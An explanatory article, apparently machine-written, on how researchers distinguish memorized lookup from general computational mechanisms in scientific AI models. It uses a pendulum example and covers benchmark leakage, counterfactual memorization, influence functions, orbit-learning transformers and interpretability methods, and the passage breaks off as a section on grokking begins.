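# Telling memorized lookup apart from general mechanisms inside scientific AI models

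## What is the difference between looking an answer up and working it out?

Scientific AI models predict things that people would otherwise have to measure or compute, such as the shape of a protein, the efficiency of a solar cell or the way a drug molecule sits in its target. They learn from examples with known answers. A trained model can get a new question right because the question closely resembles one of those examples and the old answer roughly fits. It can also get it right because it has learned a computation that works for cases unlike any of the examples. The output looks the same either way, so researchers have had to develop tests to find out which happened.

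To see the difference, suppose a model is trained on the periods of twenty pendulums on Earth, with lengths from 0.1 to 2.0 m in steps of 0.1 m, and answers every question by looking up the period of the nearest length. For small swings, the true period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the strength of gravity (9.81 m/s² on Earth, 1.62 m/s² on the Moon).

| Question | Nearest entry | Formula | Error of nearest entry |
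|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m, Earth | 2.01 s | 2.01 s | none |
| 1.04 m, Earth | 2.01 s | 2.05 s | about 2% |
| 4 m, Earth | 2.84 s | 4.01 s | about 29% |
| 1.0 m, Moon | 2.01 s | 4.94 s | about 59% |

For the 1.0 m pendulum on Earth, the list and the formula agree, so you can't tell from "2.01 s" alone which one produced it. For a 1.04 m pendulum, the nearest entry on the list is still accurate enough for most purposes. On the Moon, the listed period is less than half the true value, but it is still given to the same number of decimals.

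A *training neighbor* is a training example close to the question under some stated measure of similarity. If the measure is length, the 1.0 m entry is the training neighbor of the 1.04 m question. The choice of measure matters because a 1.0 m pendulum on the Moon matches a training example exactly in length but is far from all twenty in gravity. *Memorization* means storing information about particular training examples in a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Lookup* means answering by recognizing a training neighbor and reproducing or lightly adapting its answer. Memorization can occur without lookup, because a model could store all twenty periods and still compute every answer from the formula. A *general mechanism* is an internal computation that gives right answers across a range of cases, including ones far from the training data.

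Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also states the contrast without physics, using description length L, the number of bits it takes to write something down. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The hypothesis offers real compression when L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), that is, when writing down the hypothesis plus whatever it leaves unexplained takes fewer bits than writing out the data in full. A lookup table never meets this condition. With two hundred pendulums instead of twenty, it grows tenfold, while the formula stays one line long. Compression alone is not enough, though, because a model can also compress its data through an accidental cue, such as a photo background that happens to go with the right label.

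### Between the table and the formula

Most real models probably sit somewhere between these extremes. Plain copying returns the stored 2.01 s. A slightly better method draws a straight line between the entries for 1.0 and 1.1 m and reads off the value at 1.04 m. This reduces the error from 2% to about 0.03%, which is too small to catch with a stopwatch. However, extending the line through the last two entries to 4 m gives an answer that is 6.5% too long, and the method still returns Earth values on the Moon.

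A model can also recognize what kind of thing a question is about and give the answer typical of that kind. Asked for the period of a grandfather clock's pendulum, it answers two seconds, because nearly all such clocks have a pendulum about a meter long. That answer comes from the statistics of grandfather clocks rather than any single training example, so it is wrong for the rare clock whose pendulum is much longer or shorter.

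*Recombination* means building an answer from known pieces in an arrangement absent from training. For example, if the string of a 1.0 m pendulum catches on a peg halfway down, directly below the pivot, the pendulum spends half of each cycle at a length of 1.0 m and half at 0.5 m. Its period is half of 2.01 s plus half of 1.42 s, or 1.71 s. A model with only the table and a way of joining halves can get this right. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, develops a theory of such composition for diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. In Favero's simplified data, where small parts nest inside larger ones, a model assembles new samples from learned features, and the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Recombination can therefore produce answers well beyond any single example, but it still depends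 on the pieces being correct. On the Moon, the table's periods for both lengths would be wrong, so the combined period would be too.

Rules are at the opposite end of the range from lookup, but even rules vary in how widely they apply. A model that had learned only that quadrupling a pendulum's length doubles its period would be exactly right at 4 m and still right at 40 m. It would fail on the Moon because it contains nothing about gravity.

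### Why a good test score does not settle it

Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part they set aside. Suppose the pendulum table has an entry for every millimeter of length, and a tester withholds a random tenth of them. Nearly every withheld length still has a listed length one millimeter away, so around 1 m the table's answers are off by only about 0.05%, which makes it as accurate as the formula for practical purposes.

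*Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (Roohi, 2026) describes the same situation in models of very thin gases. Researchers run a simulation over a dense grid of settings, then split the runs at random into training and test sets. Roohi argues that this test measures interpolation between near-duplicates and reveals almost nothing about how the model performs on new designs, which are the reason for building it. The criticism includes work from Roohi's own group.

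Laboratory data can contain the same trap even when nobody designed a grid. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, examined a public archive of perovskite solar cells. Of the 23,620 devices left after cleaning, 62.3% share their full recorded recipe with at least one other device, mostly because a single publication reports a batch of cells made the same way. Han and Zhou built a lookup table that does no learning. It predicts a cell's efficiency as the median of its duplicates in the training set, or as the overall training median if it has no duplicates there. In the test set-up of the best published model, the table's average error was 2.934 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 2.936 for the model. On a split of the cleaned archive that kept duplicates together, the table did no better than guessing the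 median every time.

On cells from institutions absent from training, the best of thirteen learned models had an error of 2.912 points, against 3.161 for a method that averages the most similar known cells. So the models contain something beyond recall, but much less than the best random-split error of 1.973 would suggest. Among seven models that Han and Zhou refitted on repeated splits, a model's rank on a random split did not usefully predict its rank on new institutions.

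Models of peptides, which are short protein chains, show a similar drop in performance. In *Refnd* (2026), a neural network predicting how potently peptides act against microbes reached a correlation of 0.664 with the measurements on a random split, compared with 0.599 for a simple linear model. When related sequences were kept on the same side of the split, both fell to about 0.51, and the linear model was slightly ahead. The network's extra flexibility seems to have mostly improved its recall of sequences related to the test peptides.

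Part of the trouble is the word "generalization," which in machine learning usually means accuracy on unseen examples that statistically resemble the training data. Rowan (2026) argues in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* that science needs a stricter sense, accuracy outside the region the training data cover. For example, an engineer who has measured the stiffness of a metal sample will use that number for a bridge of any shape.

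Even success on new cases does not always show how a model gets its answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further, on a small dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law to predict orbits. Its force predictions were poor, and the law that best described them was nonsensical and changed from one slice of the data to another.

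*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces that failure to assumptions missing from the network. Transformers given simple assumptions, such as spatial smoothness and a focus on recent positions, did learn Newtonian motion. Networks that received a long history of past positions learned a Keplerian model, which fits the geometry of the whole orbit, while those that received a short history learned a Newtonian model based on local forces. Both models predict orbits, but only the Newtonian one also applies to questions about force.

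### Rules and exceptions in the same model

A model can look up some answers and work out others. Suppose someone mistyped the period of the 0.7 m pendulum as 1.77 s instead of 1.68 s. A large enough network can learn both the formula and the typo, giving 1.77 s at 0.7 m and the correct 1.69 s at 0.71 m.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, model this difference mathematically. Each training example is a random point in a high-dimensional space. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a fixed rule (which side of a hidden plane the point lies on). With probability ε, the label is random, so the network can only memorize it. They test the same network on recalling the random labels and on applying the rule to new points. Networks with spare capacity can do both, but often with a trade-off,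 since a penalty on large weights may improve performance on the rule and worsen recall. In their experiment on images, deeper networks that learn their own features largely avoided this trade-off. Language requires both abilities, because a speaker can form "jumped" by rule but has to memorize "went".

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that when some images occur many times in the training data, diffusion models memorize those and generalize from the rest. Memorization and generalization may even use some of the same components. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that in language models, the components active in general reasoning appear to be a subset of those active in recalling memorized noise.

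Studies seem to disagree about whether models memorize or generalize first, but both orders may be right because the studies varied different things. Favero's diffusion models generalize before they memorize as training goes on, and *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual shift in the same direction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead varied the amount of training data in *How much do language models memorize?* They defined memorization as the information a model holds about one specific dataset, and found that language models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. The terms "lookup" and "general mechanism" describe particular answers, so a single model can produce both kinds.

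### Stored in the weights or supplied at run time

A student can learn the pendulum table by heart or have it open on the desk. A model can likewise use information stored in its weights during training, which is available for every later question, or material supplied with a particular question. A language model may receive search results, and a protein model often receives a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of evolutionarily related protein sequences lined up position by position. Copying from such material is run-time retrieval. It resembles lookup, but the source need not have been in the training data.

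The difference affects how experimenters can test a model. They can remove the search results and ask again, but removing an example from the weights is much harder and usually means retraining the model without it. A result that appeared only after training ended cannot be in the weights, though a search may find it.

Retrieval also doesn't rule out a general mechanism. Applying the pendulum formula on the Moon requires the Moon's gravitational acceleration, 1.62 m/s², and a model that searches for this figure and then computes the period has worked the answer out. Rowan notes that all scientific models depend on data, at least for measured constants.

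### Failure without warning

Lookup works well near known cases. For a workshop that builds pendulums between 0.1 and 2.0 m long, and only on Earth, a table with interpolation is as good as the formula for most purposes. But nothing in the table's output shows whether a pendulum is outside the conditions the table covers.

*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether video generators produce the physics that a user requests, such as a ball flying under a stated gravity. Earlier work had suggested that, outside the usual range, a generator might revert to a default such as Earth gravity or stick at the nearest value in its training. The pendulum table does both, giving Earth periods on the Moon and the 2.0 m period for every longer pendulum. Two of the three generators failed in a different way. Where their motion was clean enough to measure, it settled on one of a few fixed wrong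 values, and the random seed that starts each generation determined which one, whatever the request. Each clip obeyed a consistent law with the wrong constant, so a viewer would have had no reason to suspect any single clip. The test scenes were bare synthetic drawings, and the generators might do better with ordinary footage.

Disagreement among several models can reveal the problem, but not reliably. Rowan trained ten networks from different random starting points on the same noiseless data, and they agreed inside the training region and tended to diverge outside it. But models can agree on a wrong answer, as ten copies of the pendulum table would for the period on the Moon. Roohi warns that uncertainty estimates from groups of networks like Rowan's are poorly calibrated far from the training data, where users need them most.

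### Is the distinction only one of degree?

Several of these authors doubt that there is a sharp line between the two. Freeborn places memorization and full understanding at opposite ends of a continuum, with most real systems in between, and *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* likewise finds a gradual boundary. A more radical view drops the distinction and holds that all that matters is how wide a range a model works over. Rowan starts close to this position, treating models as instruments of prediction and asking about their scope.

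There are good arguments for the view that the pendulum formula is simply a table with a much wider range. The formula too has limits, because it assumes small swings. For a pendulum released at 60 degrees, the true period is about 7% longer than the formula predicts. Freeborn makes the same point with a physicist who catches balls by practiced skill, which would probably fail on the Moon. Newton's laws would hold there, but they fail near the speed of light.

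Scientists rarely know in advance which cases a model will need to handle. Tests establish its accuracy at the points tested, and the interesting questions tend to lie elsewhere. Once a question involves more than a length and a gravity, it is also hard to judge how far a new case is from the training data. Freeborn cites work showing that, with a hundred or more input variables, almost any new input falls outside the envelope of that data. If someone can show that a model computes √(L/g), they can predict its accuracy at 40 m before anyone builds the pendulum, and predict that it will go wrong on wide swings. A test score for lengths between 0.1 and 2.0 m supports neither prediction. The range over which a model is accurate may well be what matters in the end, but its mechanism is some of the best evidence about that range.

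Rowan goes further and claims that a model generalizes only if its builder has given it the same mathematical form as the process behind the data, so training alone cannot make it general. Rowan grants that the claim has no definitive proof, but one of Freeborn's experiments supports it. A network that drew curves through Tycho Brahe's records of Mars reproduced the positions but gave no orbit. A second version, restricted in advance to elliptical orbits, recovered the planet's period and estimated its eccentricity at 0.096, close to the true value of 0.093. The transformers in *From Kepler to Newton* make Rowan's condition look too strict, because the assumptions they needed were generic ones about space and time and did not include a law of gravity.

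## What can be learned from a model's answers alone?

Most users of a scientific model see only its inputs and outputs. Researchers use five main methods to try to infer from these how the model works. They sort test questions by distance from the training data, compare the model with plain lookup, change an input so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, retrain the model without some of its examples, or trace an answer back to the examples that shaped it. Retraining and tracing also require access to the training process, but researchers still judge the model by how its answers change.

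### Sorting questions by distance

A *similarity-stratified test* reports accuracy separately for questions at different distances from the training data. The tester chooses a measure of similarity, finds the closest training example to each question, groups the questions into bands by how close that example is, and computes the accuracy in each band. Accuracy should fall steeply from the nearest band to the farthest if the model relies on lookup, and stay flat if it uses a general mechanism. The pendulum table fits the lookup pattern, with almost no error near its entries and 29% error at 4 m.

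A formula's accuracy can also fall with distance from the table. Suppose the longest test pendulums also swing the widest. The small-swing formula is about 7% off for a release at 60 degrees, so its error would rise with distance for a reason unrelated to memory. Unusual cases in real data are often harder as well. To check for this, researchers can run a method that has no training data, such as a direct physical simulation, on the same bands. If its accuracy falls just as much, difficulty is enough to explain the drop.

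The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a model appears to use lookup or a general mechanism. A 1.0 m pendulum on the Moon falls in the nearest band if similarity is based only on length. The table's answer for it is off by 59%, so lookup error would seem unrelated to distance. A measure that includes irrelevant details, such as the color of the bob, places near-duplicates in the far bands, which makes lookup appear to generalize. Protein researchers face this problem when they calibrate scores for how new a fold is.

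Many testers avoid choosing a measure by using a date cutoff, which restricts the test to cases published after the training data were collected. If the stated date is right, this excludes the test cases themselves, but the training data may still include close neighbors. For example, a 1.001 m pendulum timed next year would pass the cutoff, yet the entry for a 1.0 m pendulum gives its period to within 0.05%. Laboratories also return to the same materials and publish them in batches, as seen in Han and Zhou's solar cell archive.

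### Comparing the model with plain lookup

A *retrieval baseline* is a simple method that only finds and reuses known examples. The tester gives it the same questions as the model and compares their errors. When the errors are about equal, as they were for Han and Zhou's lookup table and the best published solar cell model, the score is no evidence that the model does more than look things up. It doesn't prove that the model is a lookup table either, because a formula and a dense table would also have about equal errors.

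A model that beats the baseline may only be doing a better kind of lookup. At 1.04 m, copying the nearest pendulum entry gives an error of 2% and interpolation gives 0.03%, so a neural network with an error of 0.5% would beat the first method but not the second. A fair comparison therefore needs several baselines, including some that interpolate. Even then, a network could beat them all if it had learned only a better measure of similarity.

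### Changing the input

A *counterfactual input* is close to a familiar case but changes something that determines the correct answer. For example, moving the 1.0 m pendulum to the Moon changes its period from 2.01 to 4.94 s. A model that still answers 2.01 s is probably repeating the Earth entry, while an answer of 4.94 s rules that out. Researchers have applied the same idea by mutating a protein's drug-binding site and by rewording math problems.

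Often the answer is neither correct nor the memorized value, which makes it harder to interpret. Two of the video generators that Khanbayov and Kurban tested followed neither the requested gravity nor a default such as Earth's. An answer of 3.2 s for the Moon pendulum would rule out plain copying but would not show what the model had done instead.

The test can also mislead when the model's inputs don't reflect the change. A network whose only input is a pendulum's length will give the Earth period on the Moon, even if it computes that period from a formula. A small change may leave the old answer nearly right, while a large one can make the input so unnatural that the model fails for that reason. However, the test doesn't require access to the training data, only a good guess at what the memorized answer would be.

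### Retraining without the example

*Held-out retraining* means training a model again with a chosen group of examples removed, then testing it on that group. If accuracy collapses, the original model depended on those examples, but if it holds up, the rest of the data were enough. Both models answer the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score for a single training example x:

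mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

The score uses averages because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data produce different networks. Suppose someone trains 200 networks on random halves of a pendulum dataset, so that about 100 see any given entry, and counts an answer as correct when it matches the listed value. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

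| Training example | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m, mistyped as 1.77 s | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 m, with other entries every millimeter | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.01 |
| A garbled entry that training rarely fits | 6 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.04 |

A network could get 1.77 s only from the typo itself, so the typo scores high. The garbled entry scores low because even the networks trained on it seldom learned it. The 1.0 m entry also scores low, but this doesn't rule out lookup, because a network that only looks things up could still answer correctly without that entry by using the one at 0.999 m. To detect such lookup, the tester has to remove all the nearby entries, for instance every pendulum between 0.9 and 1.1 m.

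Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of low score in real text. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 300 of the models had not seen any given document, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document. A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65. A notice about stock options, written from a template and nearly identical to notices for other companies, scored 0.036. The hardest texts also scored low, because no model learned them well. The models went through their training data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models, so the high scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary training.

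Few developers could afford to train a large model 400 times. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models trained on random halves of the data gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of an example's effect. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a test that needs no retraining. A language model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that placeholder name is common. The test divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A ratio near 1 means the continuation is just common, while a large ratio means it is tied to that opening.

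Across 50 passages, this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score, which required a separate retraining for each passage, so the ratio is a useful filter but not a substitute for retraining. In the largest Llama and OPT language models that Tiwari and colleagues examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion called memorized were common ones. Asking about many unrelated clocks would similarly expose the model that answers "two seconds" for any grandfather clock.

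### Tracing an answer to its training examples

*Data attribution* gives each training example a score for its contribution to a particular answer. The obvious method is to retrain once without each example and see how the answer changes, but a million examples would take a million training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result from one trained model. The calculation imagines giving an example slightly more weight during training and works out how the model's weights, and then its answer, would shift. For a training example z and an output φ,

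influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the model's error on z, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights, and its inverse converts a push on the weights into the distance they move. With n training examples, removing z changes the output by about −1/n times z's influence.

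Suppose a model consists of a single number, the average of five timings of one pendulum. The timings are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5 s, so its answer is 2.1 s. The formula gives the last timing an influence of 0.4, so removing it should change the answer by −0.4/5, or −0.08 s. This estimate is close to the true change of −0.1 s and doesn't require fitting the model again.

Influence functions are derived from assumptions that neural networks usually violate, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), which also notes that these functions tend to miss the effects of groups of examples. This can make lookup harder to detect, because an answer supported by ten near-duplicates may not depend noticeably on any one of them. Randomness in training also makes influence harder to measure. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found examples that greatly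 change the spread of a model's possible outputs across training runs without necessarily changing the average.

Influence that comes mostly from a few closely similar training examples suggests lookup, while influence spread over many dissimilar examples suggests something more general. But strong influence between two examples may also mean that the model handles both by the same rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on a network trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), in which influence reflected which internal circuit each example relied on.

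Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, used that possibility to test networks that simulate fluids. Given the state of a gas on a grid, the networks predict its state one time step later. The training data contained 6,500 simulated flows from each of three families of starting conditions. All the flows obey the same equations, which do not change with time. A network that had learned those equations should therefore apply what it learned from one moment or family to others.

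Amarel and colleagues estimated how a small training step on one flow state would change the error on another. For both network designs they tried, the effect faded quickly as the two states moved apart in time and was almost absent between families of flows. Results for the conservation of mass and energy followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the networks mostly interpolate among nearby examples and have not learned one law for all the flows.

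This is good evidence that the networks treat the flows separately, but it has a confound. The simulated gas develops from simple waves into turbulence, so states far apart in time also look very different, and a network might use different weights for them even if it were accurate on both. Retraining without one family and measuring the error on that family would show more directly how much the separation matters.

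### When the training data are closed

Many developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, which blocks most of these tests. Without the data, an outsider cannot measure how far a question is from the training examples, build a retrieval baseline from those examples, compute their influence or retrain the model. An outsider can still use counterfactual inputs or write questions whose answers did not exist when training ended. Another option is to search a public dataset in place of the hidden one. A close match suggests that the model may have seen the case, but finding no match proves little, because the unpublished data could contain one.

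### Training data that leave the law undetermined

A model can pass a carefully withheld test set, even with open data, because none of the examples would expose its error. In *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026) analyzed this problem for linear differential equations, which describe, for example, how a stretched string sags under small loads. When the loads and sags are measured at fixed points, the true law is a grid of numbers, or matrix, A, that turns a list of loads f into a list of sags u = Af. They trained a model of the same form, u = Wf, and asked when W becomes equal to A.

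A string has two hooks, one third and two thirds of the way along. In suitable units, a load of 1 on either hook lowers that hook by 2 and the other by 1, so a load of 1 on each lowers both by 3. If every training example has equal loads on both hooks, a model whose weights all start at zero learns to add the two loads and multiply by 1.5. This is correct for every equal pair, including pairs withheld from training. With a load of 1 on the left hook only, however, the model predicts that both hooks drop by 1.5, when the left actually drops by 2 and the right by 1, and training on more equal pairs would not correct this error.

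The general result has the same structure. Training leads to

W = A U Uᵀ + W₀ (I − U Uᵀ)

where W₀ holds the starting weights, I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged, and U Uᵀ picks out the part of a load pattern that the training examples covered. On that part the model follows the true law. On the rest it keeps whatever its starting weights happened to give. The amount of data does not appear in the formula, only the variety.

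The string example also shows how a sensible measure of similarity can fail. If the training loads ran from 0 to 10, the model handles a pair of loads of 1,000 perfectly even though it is far outside the data, but gets a single load of 1 wrong even though it is close to the data. The model's accuracy here depends on whether the training data included that kind of pattern.

Queiruga and colleagues then built 25 datasets from different families of mathematical functions, trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other 24. The linear model did well when its training family contained the test family. When it didn't, the error could be more than a hundred million times the training error. The linear model recovered the true law when trained on random piecewise-linear functions, which are varied enough to cover every pattern on the grid. Neural networks, including two designs made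 for differential equations, also often failed on unfamiliar families. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, and the evidence for them is experimental.

Rowan argues that a model must share the mathematical form of the process it describes. That may be necessary, but it is not enough, since the linear model had the right form and still failed. More varied data do not always help, either. When Queiruga and colleagues supplied the equation and fitted only its one physical constant, training on more complicated polynomials made the constant less accurate, because the fit adjusted it to offset errors from approximating the equation on a grid.

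### Testing an orbit model for Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues used a different kind of behavioral test, called an *inductive bias probe*, in their study of planetary orbits. They reasoned that a learner reveals its assumptions when it has to extrapolate from very little data. For example, a physicist who sees a few values of an unknown quantity might guess that it depends on mass and distance, and extrapolate accordingly. In the probe, researchers give a trained model many small new tasks and examine how it extrapolates in each one.

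Their transformer had 109 million weights and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It received coordinates as if they were words, with 7,000 possible values per coordinate. On new systems, its average squared error in predicting the next position was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 orbit histories with an artificial quantity calculated from the state. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and had it predict the quantity for other orbits. If the transformer used the state to extrapolate, histories with nearly the same state should receive nearly the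 same predictions across the copies. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The team obtained the poor force predictions by fine-tuning the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across a much larger set of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

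| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain distance. To check that the search was not the cause, Vafa and colleagues ran it on a nearest-neighbor model that had access to the true state. This comparison model predicted each force from the two training points with the most similar states. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

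A form of lookup therefore passed the test. The test points had been chosen for their closeness to training points, and two neighbors picked with the right measure of similarity were enough to reproduce Newton's law. The fine-tuned transformer's failure therefore shows that it did not group situations by their physical state, but a success would not have shown that it computed gravity from a formula.

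The same probe on the board game Othello suggests that a model may instead learn only what it needs to identify legal moves, which is all its training required. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. However, the probe's scores evidently missed some useful knowledge of the board. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored no better than an untrained one, yet it was much better at learning a new task based on the board, deciding which color had more pieces (96% accuracy against 75%).

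Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune commercial language models, so they put ten force values in the prompt and asked for the rest. The three models they tried in 2025 mostly did badly. However, they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Newer models may well do better.

### Replies to the orbit study

One reply, in *From Kepler to Newton*, is that the problem lay in how the transformer received its coordinates. Each of the 7,000 values began training as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from data that neighboring values are close together in space. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the symbols captured 86% of its variation, and circular orbits broke up into four blurred clumps. Without accurate positions, a network cannot accurately calculate distances or the inverse-square force that depends on them.

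The networks that did learn a Newtonian model received continuous coordinates, with noise added during training to keep small errors from building up. They saw only the last two positions and represented the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). The Keplerian networks, which saw a hundred positions, predicted orbits better. A developer choosing by prediction accuracy would therefore have picked a network that represented force less exactly.

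Even the Newtonian networks learned less than Newton's full law. Every orbit in the experiment circled a fixed center with the same gravitational strength, so the force depended only on position. The result doesn't show whether the networks could predict orbits around a star of a different mass.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained only a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from another model's internal activations. Their probe could only compute a weighted sum of those activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, its force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a similar readout from the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning,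 the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance but not mass, which they attribute to narrow data in which every star had the same mass.

That explanation fits the experiment on our solar system. It fits the table of formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say those formulas came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied star masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe also matches Newton's only partly: it contains the inverse-square term, but mass appears in a separate added term instead of multiplying the force. And as Vafa and colleagues had argued, a probe can read information in a network that the network doesn't use to make predictions.

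Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can mislead in the opposite direction. In simulations of a supernova, the networks predicted the explosion poorly, and a probe on the unchanged network failed to recover the explosion's energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. The network had learned the answer during fine-tuning, so a tester who saw only the 18% error would have credited the original network with knowledge it lacked.

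In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried adding physics during the original training. They trained some orbit transformers to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. The extra task reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), although the ordinary version's results varied widely between runs. To test forces, they fine-tuned each model on 25 force values per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The ordinary transformer scored 0.34. The best of nine versions, which had learned to link changes in its internal representation to each planet's motion, scored only 0.54, in a single training run. This test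 also changed all the transformer's weights, so Internò and colleagues' objection applies here too. A different version, which compared the positions and motions of pairs of bodies, forecast orbits best.

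## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

Part of the argument about the orbit transformer concerned its *activations*, the numbers a network computes between input and answer. Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can record these numbers, or change some of them mid-calculation and see what happens to the answer. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods. The work is relevant to detecting lookup because a table and a formula may give the same answer but must reach it by different steps.

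### The tools

Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's period from its length and the strength of gravity. The training data cover lengths from 0.1 to 2.0 m on Earth, but only from 1.0 to 2.0 m on the Moon.

A researcher can look for the pendulum formula with a *probe*, a small model trained to estimate √(L/g) from the network's activations for many pendulums. If the probe stays accurate for 4 m pendulums, which neither it nor the network saw in training, the network is more likely to have a general mechanism. If the probe's estimates rise in steps, one per training example, and stop rising at 2.0 m, the network is more likely to be storing entries. A flexible probe can learn to compute the quantity itself, so researchers check whether the same probe learns arbitrary labels equally well.

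*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. The researcher runs the network on a 0.5 m pendulum on Earth (period 1.42 s) and a 1.0 m pendulum on the Moon (period 4.94 s). They then repeat the Moon run, replacing the activations that seem to represent length with those from the Earth run. A network that uses the formula should now output 3.49 s, the correct period for a 0.5 m pendulum on the Moon, even though no such pendulum appeared in either run or in the training data. A network that looks answers up is more likely to output a stored period, such as 1.42 or 4.94 s.

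*Ablation* removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the network relies on lookup, the damage should be narrow, such as spoiling the answer at 0.7 m but not at other lengths. If removing a part instead makes the network predict the same period for Earth and Moon pendulums of equal length, whatever their length, that part probably supplied gravity to a computation that all the answers share.

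*Steering* adds a fixed pattern to the activations to raise or lower an internal quantity. If the network uses the formula, raising its internal value of gravity should shorten the predicted period by the same percentage at every length, because the period is proportional to 1/√g. If the network uses a table, the predicted period would tend to stay the same at first, then jump to another stored value as the steering gets stronger.

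A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. It approximates them as

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is constant, each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes active features, so most of the f's are zero for any one input. Features that respond to a single training example or a tight cluster of them favor lookup, while features that track length or gravity across the whole range, including new pendulums, favor a general mechanism. However, Barez and colleagues list several common failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, single features that split into several, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Splitting matters most here, because it can make one broad rule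 look like a collection of narrow entries.

Researchers tend to find a candidate mechanism by reading a model's activations with probes or sparse autoencoders. They then test it by changing the activations through patching, ablation or steering, because only these interventions show what affects the answer.

### How a network learned to add on a clock

The best-known fully described mechanism is for addition in modular (clock) arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

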